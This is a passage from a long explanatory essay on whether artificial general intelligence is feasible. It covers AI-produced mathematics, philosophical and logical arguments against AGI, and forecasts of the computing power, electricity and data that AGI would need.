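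A more direct test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by a model it has not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one of the famous open problems that Dean and Naibo list. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special family of geometric objects. The full Hodge conjecture is also on Dean and Naibo's list.

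Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes this check is almost certainly valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have not had time to referee hundreds of papers in the few days since publication. The safest conclusion for now is that AI has very probably proved many new theorems, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many are important.

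Dean and Naibo could still describe the method as generating and testing. OpenAI's procedure may resemble that of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 system. As Varoquaux explains, a model of that kind learns from existing proofs to suggest new steps, a checker filters out the invalid ones, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for valid steps. But the number of candidates matters more than whether there is a test at the end. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with 50 possibilities at each. A blind search would have to cover about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations. If a trained model has a 90% chance of choosing a suitable step each time, it gets the whole proof right in about one attempt out of 38,000, and a laboratory can easily run that many. With 1,000 steps, though, the same model would succeed about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Training makes much longer proofs reachable, but the number of attempts needed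 still grows exponentially with length, so mathematics can become far easier at the level where people work today and still have endless hard questions.

The point about logical form looks more vulnerable. The Hodge result has the form "for every object of one kind, there is an object of another kind", which is more complex than the three examples from 2024 and than a bare claim that some finite object exists. If the proof is correct, AI is no longer limited to logically simple statements. Logical form was also never a reliable measure of difficulty. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has an extremely simple form but has been open since 1742. Dean and Naibo also ask how closely logical form and difficulty are related.

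No number of successes could refute the claim that proof discovery is hard in general, since there will always be infinitely many open questions. But they also predicted that AI would not radically change how hard it is to settle open questions in practice, and two years later that prediction is already in doubt. It will probably prove wrong if most of the 722 results hold up and the model can also settle questions that other people choose. So far OpenAI has selected what to publish, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed.

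### What a relevant hardness result would need

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far in arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people because its results mainly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. Online payments rely on a practical hardness claim that nobody can factor a number of about 600 digits if it is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes. Cryptographers specify which numbers they mean, how long they are and how much computing the best known attack would need. They make no such claim about whole numbers in general, since half are even and can be divided by two.

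A hardness result about AGI would have to be similarly specific. It would first need a mathematical description of the tasks people can do, or at least of some property that makes them hard to learn. Hirahara and Nanashima's work on learning from past observations suggests what such a property might look like. In their characterisation, whether an efficient method can learn to predict a sequence depends on how well a program can compress it by using each part to anticipate the next. A sceptic would have to show that human behaviour lacks the kind of compressibility that efficient learning needs, although language models already compress written text very well.

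The result would also have to apply to typical tasks and to learners with a well-chosen inductive bias. It would need to give actual quantities, because a computation whose running time grows exponentially may still be feasible for problems of the size that people deal with. And it would have to concern competence, because AGI only has to match what people can achieve, while Van Rooij and colleagues ask for a machine that behaves as people do. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human without imitating human players, so other methods could still work even if imitation is proved intractable.

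Finally, billions of children have learned to think like people, so the result could not show that this is infeasible for every learner. It would have to identify something that children start with and show that engineers can neither copy it nor find a substitute.

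## Is there a reason why no program could match the human mind?

The Ingenia theorem doesn't rule out a program that matches the human mind, if anyone had enough time to find it. Other critics believe no such program can exist, or that nobody could build one whatever resources they had. The example of human brains doesn't refute their view, because they deny that a brain works by running a program. Their arguments come from the physics of complex systems, from mathematical logic and from the philosophy of skill.

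### Systems that no equation captures

Barry Smith, a philosopher, and Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, set out the physical argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and defended it again in October 2026. The argument has three premises.

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states.
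2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), they also think nobody can engineer a machine that rivals a crow's cognitive performance.

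Landgrebe and Smith's case for the second premise centres on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

growth of the average = (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

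growth for a typical player = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%. Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

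Machine learning depends on averages too. Developers measure a model's average error on past examples and expect a similar error on future cases, which is safe only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never settles into a fixed distribution, so good results on test data don't guarantee that a model will work well in the future.

But a non-ergodic process can be very easy to predict. Suppose a box holds two coins, one with heads on both sides and the other with tails on both sides, and you draw one at random and keep tossing it. Across many people who do this, about half the tosses are heads, but each person gets all heads or all tails, so the process isn't ergodic. Yet after one toss, you can predict every later one.

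Peters's gamble is also easy to model, as the two formulas show. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think are less regular. The argument then depends on how regular the human world is, and neither people nor machines could cope with a world that had no recurring patterns. A program with no guarantee of success may still succeed, just as a doctor who trained in 1990 might have coped with Covid-19 without any guarantee of doing so.

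### What physics allows in principle

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorems of 1989, which prove that a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like, if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can match it.

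Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems don't show that training will ever find the right parameters. They add that real life keeps producing inputs outside any fixed range, and that human behaviour may not be a stable function. They are right about training, and for that reason alone the theorems don't show that AGI is feasible. Their other two objections are weaker. A person's eyes and ears take in a limited range of signals, however strange the events that cause them. And if someone answers the same question differently on another day, we can treat the answer as a function of everything they have experienced so far, not just of the question.

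A deeper objection comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so the computer could simulate one. Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also say that the simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that affect them, and that nobody could obtain these. They argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only the course of one brain's life and would not predict an open environment.

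The last answer doesn't help Landgrebe and Smith, because any person has only one path through life. A simulation that coped with its surroundings as well as the original person did would match that person. Their point about measurement is sound, but it is an argument that nobody can find a program that matches the mind, not that no such program could exist. They call themselves strict materialists and accept that a complex system's behaviour may be computable once the equations and starting state are known. So they leave room for such a program, though they still describe AGI as mathematically impossible.

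### Must a machine copy a person?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar complaint about the book. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that complex systems are beyond any possible mathematics, not just the mathematics we have now. They compare this claim to the proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no such proof. Instead they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, which they say would have to go further than the invention of calculus. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

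Rapaport also rejects the book's premise that engineers must emulate the human brain. He argues that there is no generic brain to copy and that people's abilities vary, so an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range. In discussing driverless cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide, which no human driver has. People act on partial models of the world, and he thinks they have to, because a complete model would be too complicated to use.

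Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say that nobody can model how even a parrot deals with a new situation, at any level of exactness. This may be true, but engineers don't need a model of the parrot if they can build something that deals with the situation in its own way. Go is a closed game, but AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can match human players at it without modelling how they think.

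Even a copy of a human mind wouldn't have to be exact to be intelligent. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's claim in the book that any approximation of a complex system deviates exponentially from reality. If so, an approximate simulation of Ann would soon act differently from Ann. But Ann would also have acted differently if she had slept an hour less, and she would still be intelligent.

The third premise has another gap. A computer runs an exact mathematical procedure, but that procedure needn't be a model of a human being, and nobody has to understand in advance what a network will learn. Evolution produced brains without any mathematical model of them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that brains respond adequately to non-ergodic events without preparation. If that requires an adequate model of the world, brains must have one, so such models can exist. If it doesn't, a machine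 may not need one either. They could reply that brains cope in a way no program can, but that would assume the conclusion they set out to prove.

In a passage that Rapaport quotes, their 2022 book called it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. It didn't fully meet that standard, but it was feasible to collect enough text for a very wide range of conversations, which counts against their view.

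In 2026 they predicted that machines would fail tests that use continually renewed, non-ergodic data, because machines can't handle sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Most twenty-word sentences that people type into a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before, and the chatbot usually replies sensibly. On a more generous reading, the prediction is about new kinds of situation. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence against that version, although the games have fixed rules. A machine that ran a small business for a year about as well as a competent person, despite losing its main supplier and facing a change in the law, would be much stronger evidence. So would a robot that matched a crow at finding food in a strange city, even if the robot weren't an AGI.

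### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The argument from logic starts with formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A formal system is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence *G* that in effect means "*F* cannot prove this sentence". If *F* could prove *G*, it would contradict itself. So if *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, which means *G* is true.

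The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

1. A machine that does mathematics is a formal system *F* in physical form. Lucas, whom *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes, thought this was part of what it means to be a machine.
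2. If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence *G*.
3. A human mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that *F* can't, whichever machine *F* is.

The usual reply targets the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To go further, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the argument as assuming that insightful people can intuit this for many systems. They can for simple ones, but a program that captured everything a mathematician could work out would be enormous and would presumably reproduce her mistakes, so she would have no way to check that it never contradicted itself.

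People are not known to be consistent, and mathematicians have trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it led to a contradiction.

Penrose tried to avoid the problem in 1994. Suppose a mathematician assumes that she is *F* and that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. Adding the assumption that she is *F* to *F* gives a larger system, *F*′. She can infer that *F*′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence must be true. But *F*′ cannot prove that sentence, although she has just inferred it from the same assumptions. Penrose concludes that she is not *F*. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the argument wrongly assumes she can be certain that her reasoning is sound. A mind that is a program can avoid the contradiction by having some doubt about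 its own soundness.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the argument by denying that machines have this blind spot. Gödel showed that standard arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove a particular sentence stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any derivation and produces a proof, within arithmetic, that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. He argues that this is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by consistency.

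Artemov presents his result as overturning nearly a century of orthodox interpretation, which is a reason for caution. He also admits that a cheating procedure would pass the same formal test. Given a real derivation of 0 = 1, the procedure would use the contradiction to prove whatever it needed. He excludes such procedures by requiring an informal proof that makes sense, so part of his case still depends on judgment. The usual reply to Lucas and Penrose works whether or not Artemov is right.

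No amount of machine mathematics could refute the Gödel argument directly, because its defenders can always say that the machine has a blind spot somewhere. But whenever someone finds a contradiction in a system that good mathematicians trusted, as Russell did, the third step becomes less believable. The argument also implies that something in the brain lets people do what no program can. Penrose accepts this and has looked for a process in the brain that no computer could simulate, but nobody has found one.

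### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar logic to prove the narrower claim that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once, under special definitions of all three terms.

- An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
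- A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every single problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system *A* judges whether programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program that uses *A* to check whether the program itself will stop. If *A* answers yes, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. A yes would be wrong, so an accurate *A* never gives that answer, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but *A* cannot give that answer, so it is not human-level by the special definition. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give roughly correct probabilities instead of certain answers.

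The definition of "human-level" is so strict that people would fail it too. If Ann never says anything false, she can't assert the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence", so it is true. Bob, who trusts Ann, can assert it. By this standard Ann is not at Bob's level, and if we put Bob's name in the sentence, he is not at hers. They fail because of who the sentence is about, not because of how clever they are. Likewise, a second AI system that trusted *A* could solve the problem that *A* can't.

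Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior, and their theorem doesn't rule out AGI in the ordinary sense. It doesn't apply to systems that sometimes make mistakes, as all people and all current AI systems do. Alan Turing made a related point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

No observation can refute this theorem, but observation can show whether it matters in practice. It would matter if useful work often required an AI system to judge programs that call that same system. Panigrahy and Sharan think such cases may not be far-fetched once systems are general enough.

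### Bodies and unwritten know-how

Hubert Dreyfus drew on philosophers who treated practical activity as more basic than theory. The RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant in 1964, and he wrote a report for it called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Fjelland (2020) recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* that Dreyfus argued computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no culture.

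Dreyfus also thought that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't put it into words. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left steers left, and the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast should turn a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride.

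Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow explicit rules but experts mostly don't. When experts try to state their rules, they fall back to a lower level of skill. This partly explains the trouble with expert systems, whose builders relied on specialists to say what they knew.

Systems that learn from examples avoid this difficulty. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs even though nobody can list everything that distinguishes them. Dreyfus was largely right that experts don't follow rules they can state, but this doesn't rule out a computer having their skills. A program can follow exact instructions for adjusting its parameters without containing any explicit rule about cats.

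AlphaGo learned to judge positions that expert players could only describe as having "good shape", and Fjelland concedes that it handles tacit knowledge. But he thinks this works only in an idealised world such as a board game. In his view, computers are not in the real world, because they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act. He therefore expects them to fail Turing's test of passing for a human in conversation, and to fail at questions about cause and effect, which he thinks nobody can answer without being able to intervene in the world.

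His own examples make the first claim doubtful. An experiment on whether smoking causes lung cancer would have taken decades, so researchers compared smokers with non-smokers in the existing population. And most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from others. Today's agents can also intervene, at least in software, where they can change a line of code and see what breaks.

Fjelland tried the conversation test on Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual Turing-test contest five times. He asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku called the question dumb but couldn't explain why. But Mitsuku relied largely on patterns that its developer had written by hand, so it was the kind of program Dreyfus had criticised decades earlier. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a test with language models. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and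 with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a human character, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Although five minutes is short and fooling a judge is not the same as understanding, a system without a body passed a version of the test that Fjelland had predicted such systems would fail.

Dreyfus's case has held up best on knowledge that leaves no record. Polanyi pointed out that scientists can't learn to do experiments from textbooks alone and need instruction from someone who knows the trade. A model trained on text can learn what the textbooks say, but it doesn't get the months of laboratory experience. Current systems also still lack the long period of lasting learning from experience that people have in childhood. These are serious obstacles to replacing an experienced colleague, and more training on existing text won't remove them.

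These objections do not show that a program could never match the human mind, though. Fjelland writes that computers will never acquire humanlike intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world, but someone might build a computer that does. Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers could build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, and Rapaport takes up the idea. It is also unclear how much of a body humanlike intelligence requires. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who never walk usually develop normal intelligence, although they can see, hear and take part in family life.

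Dreyfus's argument would lose most of its remaining force if a system without a body joined a firm remotely and learned from its colleagues' corrections, about as quickly as a new employee would, to make judgments that nobody there could put into words. If robots with years of varied experience learned such work while equally capable systems without bodies kept failing at it, he would have been right that the work requires a body but wrong that no computer could do it.

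## How much computing power and data would it take?

To build a program that could match the human mind, developers would need computers fast enough to run it and, if they had to find it by training, enough computation and data for that too. Forecasters have long estimated these amounts from the human brain, and their results have changed considerably. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988, based on the brain's speed, that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

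### The speed of a brain

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and the size of a training run in total FLOP. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer in FLOP/s.

The method he relies on most counts signals between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each carries a signal roughly once a second or less often. That makes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each one, the range is

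10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A second method starts with the computing power machines need to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This gives a rough ceiling on its operations per second if each operation erases at least one bit. Carlsmith only briefly discusses the fourth method, which is based on how much information the brain moves around.

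He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. A $10,000 chip reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020, and a leading AI chip now reaches about 10¹⁵.

Simulating a brain would take memory as well as speed. At one byte per synapse, a brain's connections would fill at least 100,000 gigabytes. A leading chip of 2022 held 80 gigabytes, so storing the connections would take more than a thousand of them. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he had no room to store the connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every time step.

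### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. One network Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one photograph but took about 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", which she defined as one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model need not be AGI, since it could have these effects and still lack some human skills.

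In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made six guesses at how much computing power would be needed with the machine-learning methods of 2020, each tied to something in biology. The table gives their medians and weights from Epoch AI's guide to her work.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
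| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher because she thought engineers rarely match nature's efficiency on a first attempt, and a low figure would imply that systems like AlphaStar should already have transformed the world.

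For the brain-sized networks she used a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model needs to process what a person takes in during one second, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶ FLOP. *N* is the number of training samples, which grows with the number of parameters. *H*, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience are needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This may be a few seconds or minutes for a customer-service call, but could be years for running a company. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about 3 × 10¹⁴ samples, roughly one per parameter, the formula gives 10³² FLOP, her short-horizon figure. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and varying it alone changes the answer by a factor of 100,000.

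To estimate evolution's total computation, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 600 million years works out to around 5,000 FLOP/s per creature, which is plausible for an animal with some 300 neurons.

She then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. She assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she put the chance of it happening before 2030 at about 8%.

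### Twenty years at five times a year

The first model in Epoch AI's records to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That is already a hundred times what Carlsmith's best guess implies for a human upbringing. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ that July. If the largest runs grow by a factor *g* each year, the wait from there to Cotra's evolution anchor is

years = log(10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶)) / log *g*

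With *g* at 5, this is about 20 years. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the average over the past decade nearer 4, which would make it 24 years.

Better methods bring artificial general intelligence closer because they get the same result from less computation. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. Multiplying that factor by the yearly growth in actual computation gives the growth in effective compute.

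| Growth in computation | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Years to 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | None | 5× | 20 |
| 5× a year | 3× a year | 15× | 12 |
| 5× a year | 6× a year | 30× | 10 |

None of these rows is a forecast. On today's chips, 10⁴¹ FLOP would use more energy than the Earth receives from the sun in several thousand years. Algorithmic progress may run out too. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could reduce the computation needed for the evolution anchor by a factor of about 100,000 at most. If all of that progress were still to come, computation would still have to grow by a factor of two billion, which would take 13 years if it grew fivefold each year. Algorithms would reach their limit before then whether they improved 3 or 6 times a year, so the wait would be the same.

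The two rates also depend on each other. In a 2025 study of efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, Hans Gundlach and colleagues could attribute less than a hundredfold improvement to innovations that work equally well at any scale. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation. If training runs stopped growing, some of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

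### The parameter that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. She had assumed about 30% a year, while later measurements showed 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. A trillionfold increase takes less than 12 years at the measured rate, compared with 22 at hers.

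Cotra's figure came mostly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest. The requirement had halved every 16 months, or about 68% progress a year. She lowered this because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. But even 68% would have been much too low. Later research found that progress is much faster at the frontier than on tasks that are already easy, like matching AlexNet. Cotra had written that she'd spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of her model.

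Some of Astral Codex Ten's readers suspected a different cause. They thought social pressure had favoured a respectable date around 2050, and that Cotra would have adjusted her parameters to produce it. Alexander replied that she had used essentially the only suitable study available. One reader answered that her 2022 revision, which moved the median to 2040, changed about five other things, so she could easily have reached an earlier date before. This dispute would be hard to settle. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, makes a more specific criticism. He notes that Cotra based her estimate of how far machines lag behind brains partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

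When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model, it gave 2030 for AGI. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect, but agreement with current opinion doesn't show that the method is right. Cotra's forecasts of how fast effective compute would grow can now be checked against six years of data, but there is still little evidence to test her guesses about how much AGI would need. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent checks on influential models among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

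The limits on growth matter more than the exact threshold, because fast growth makes an error in the threshold less important. If Cotra's threshold is a hundred times too low, the date slips by only two years when growth is 10.7 times a year. If growth fell to a doubling each year, the date would slip by nearly seven years.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The most detailed study of these limits is still *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch published in August 2024. They estimated that the electricity available by 2030 would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that the supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the electricity limit in early 2029.

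A rough calculation shows why electricity is the first constraint. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 145,000 chips of Nvidia's 2022 design running at 40% of their top speed. Including cooling, they draw around 200 megawatts. If computation grew fivefold each year, it would be 3,125 times greater after five years. Even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, a 100-day run would then need about 115 gigawatts, a quarter of average electricity use in the United States. The largest AI data centres in 2026 draw about one gigawatt.

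Developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have already done, and generate their own power with gas turbines or solar farms. They can also use less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 roughly doubles a chip's speed for the same power, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. But developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times before the numbers carry too little information to be useful.

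Chip supply depends on very few factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside them. One of the three, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. More money leads to more factories, but each takes years to build.

Even with these limits, training runs could reach some of Cotra's anchors. If algorithms improve threefold each year through the 2020s, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. That would exceed her short-horizon and genome anchors and come within a factor of three of the medium-horizon one, which she weighted most heavily. The long-horizon and evolution anchors would still be far off, and growth would probably be slower by then. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that present trends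 continue to 2030 without major obstacles, and equally possible that the current approach reaches its limits by then.

### Running out of text

Language models need more text as they grow. Developers estimate the computation in pre-training as 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Together, for a data set of *D* tokens, these give

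training FLOP ≈ 6 × (*D* / 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, *D* is about 40 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion that the Chinese company Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. By the formula, that is enough text for about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount around the end of 2027. Many companies train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, to make them cheaper to run, so they will run out of text sooner. Pre-training with 10⁴¹ FLOP would take two million times the existing stock.

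The easiest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but further passes help less. Since computation rises with the square of the data, four passes would allow a training run that uses about 16 times as much computation. Pictures and video add much more material, though models learn less from them per byte.

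Synthetic data, which models write themselves, has no fixed limit, but its quality is uncertain. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare but real features of the data disappear and the text eventually becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stays limited if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. But a model learns nothing new about the world by rewriting what it already knows. Synthetic data works best when something outside the model can reject mistakes, such as a program that checks proofs.

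Reinforcement learning goes further in this direction, since the model produces its own experience. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself. Genewein and colleagues think that training on such experience might overcome the shortage of text relatively smoothly. That seems optimistic for work that no program can grade, because the gains from reinforcement learning transfer unreliably between fields.

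### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning also gives poor returns, and he expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. In 2025 he examined charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Giving the model about 100 times more computation to reason with when answering raised its score on a mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in computation for reinforcement learning gained only about half as much, so matching the full gain would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more training.

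Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold was practical while it made up a small part of training. If it uses 1% of all training compute, ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. Once it equals pre-training, ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thinks laboratories have already made the increases that add little to the total. Longer reasoning still helps, but it takes extra computing power for every question, and the chips used for it aren't available for training.

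Epoch's analyst Josh You had noticed the same problem in May 2025, but drew a milder conclusion. He expected growth in the computation used for reinforcement learning to slow to about 4 times a year, the growth rate of training computation as a whole. That would still be fast, though slower than the unusually rapid growth in the months after o1. Ord's figures also come from one early model on one kind of problem, and better training methods could improve the returns.

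Falling prices are another reason for doubt. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. If prices fell tenfold each year, the hundredfold increase in reasoning that Ord describes would cost no more after two years than the original amount did at the start. Some of the fall comes from competition between sellers, which can't cut prices for ever. The results of September 2026 show no obvious slowdown, but they came too early to test a forecast about 2027.

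### Enough computation and the wrong method

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that developers know how to use the computing power, since a faster computer is no closer to thinking without suitable software. Carlsmith says repeatedly that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough only with the right software, which could be very hard to create.

Robin Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that machines passed the cockroach's computing power long ago, but he doubted that anyone could build a machine that matches an insect. A cockroach has about a million neurons, so if Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain scales with the number of neurons, a cockroach needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which a phone can provide. Hanson wanted an artificial bee to survive in a hive, or at least in a simulated world with predators, parasites and all the other obstacles that insects face, rather than just perform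 a bee's dance.

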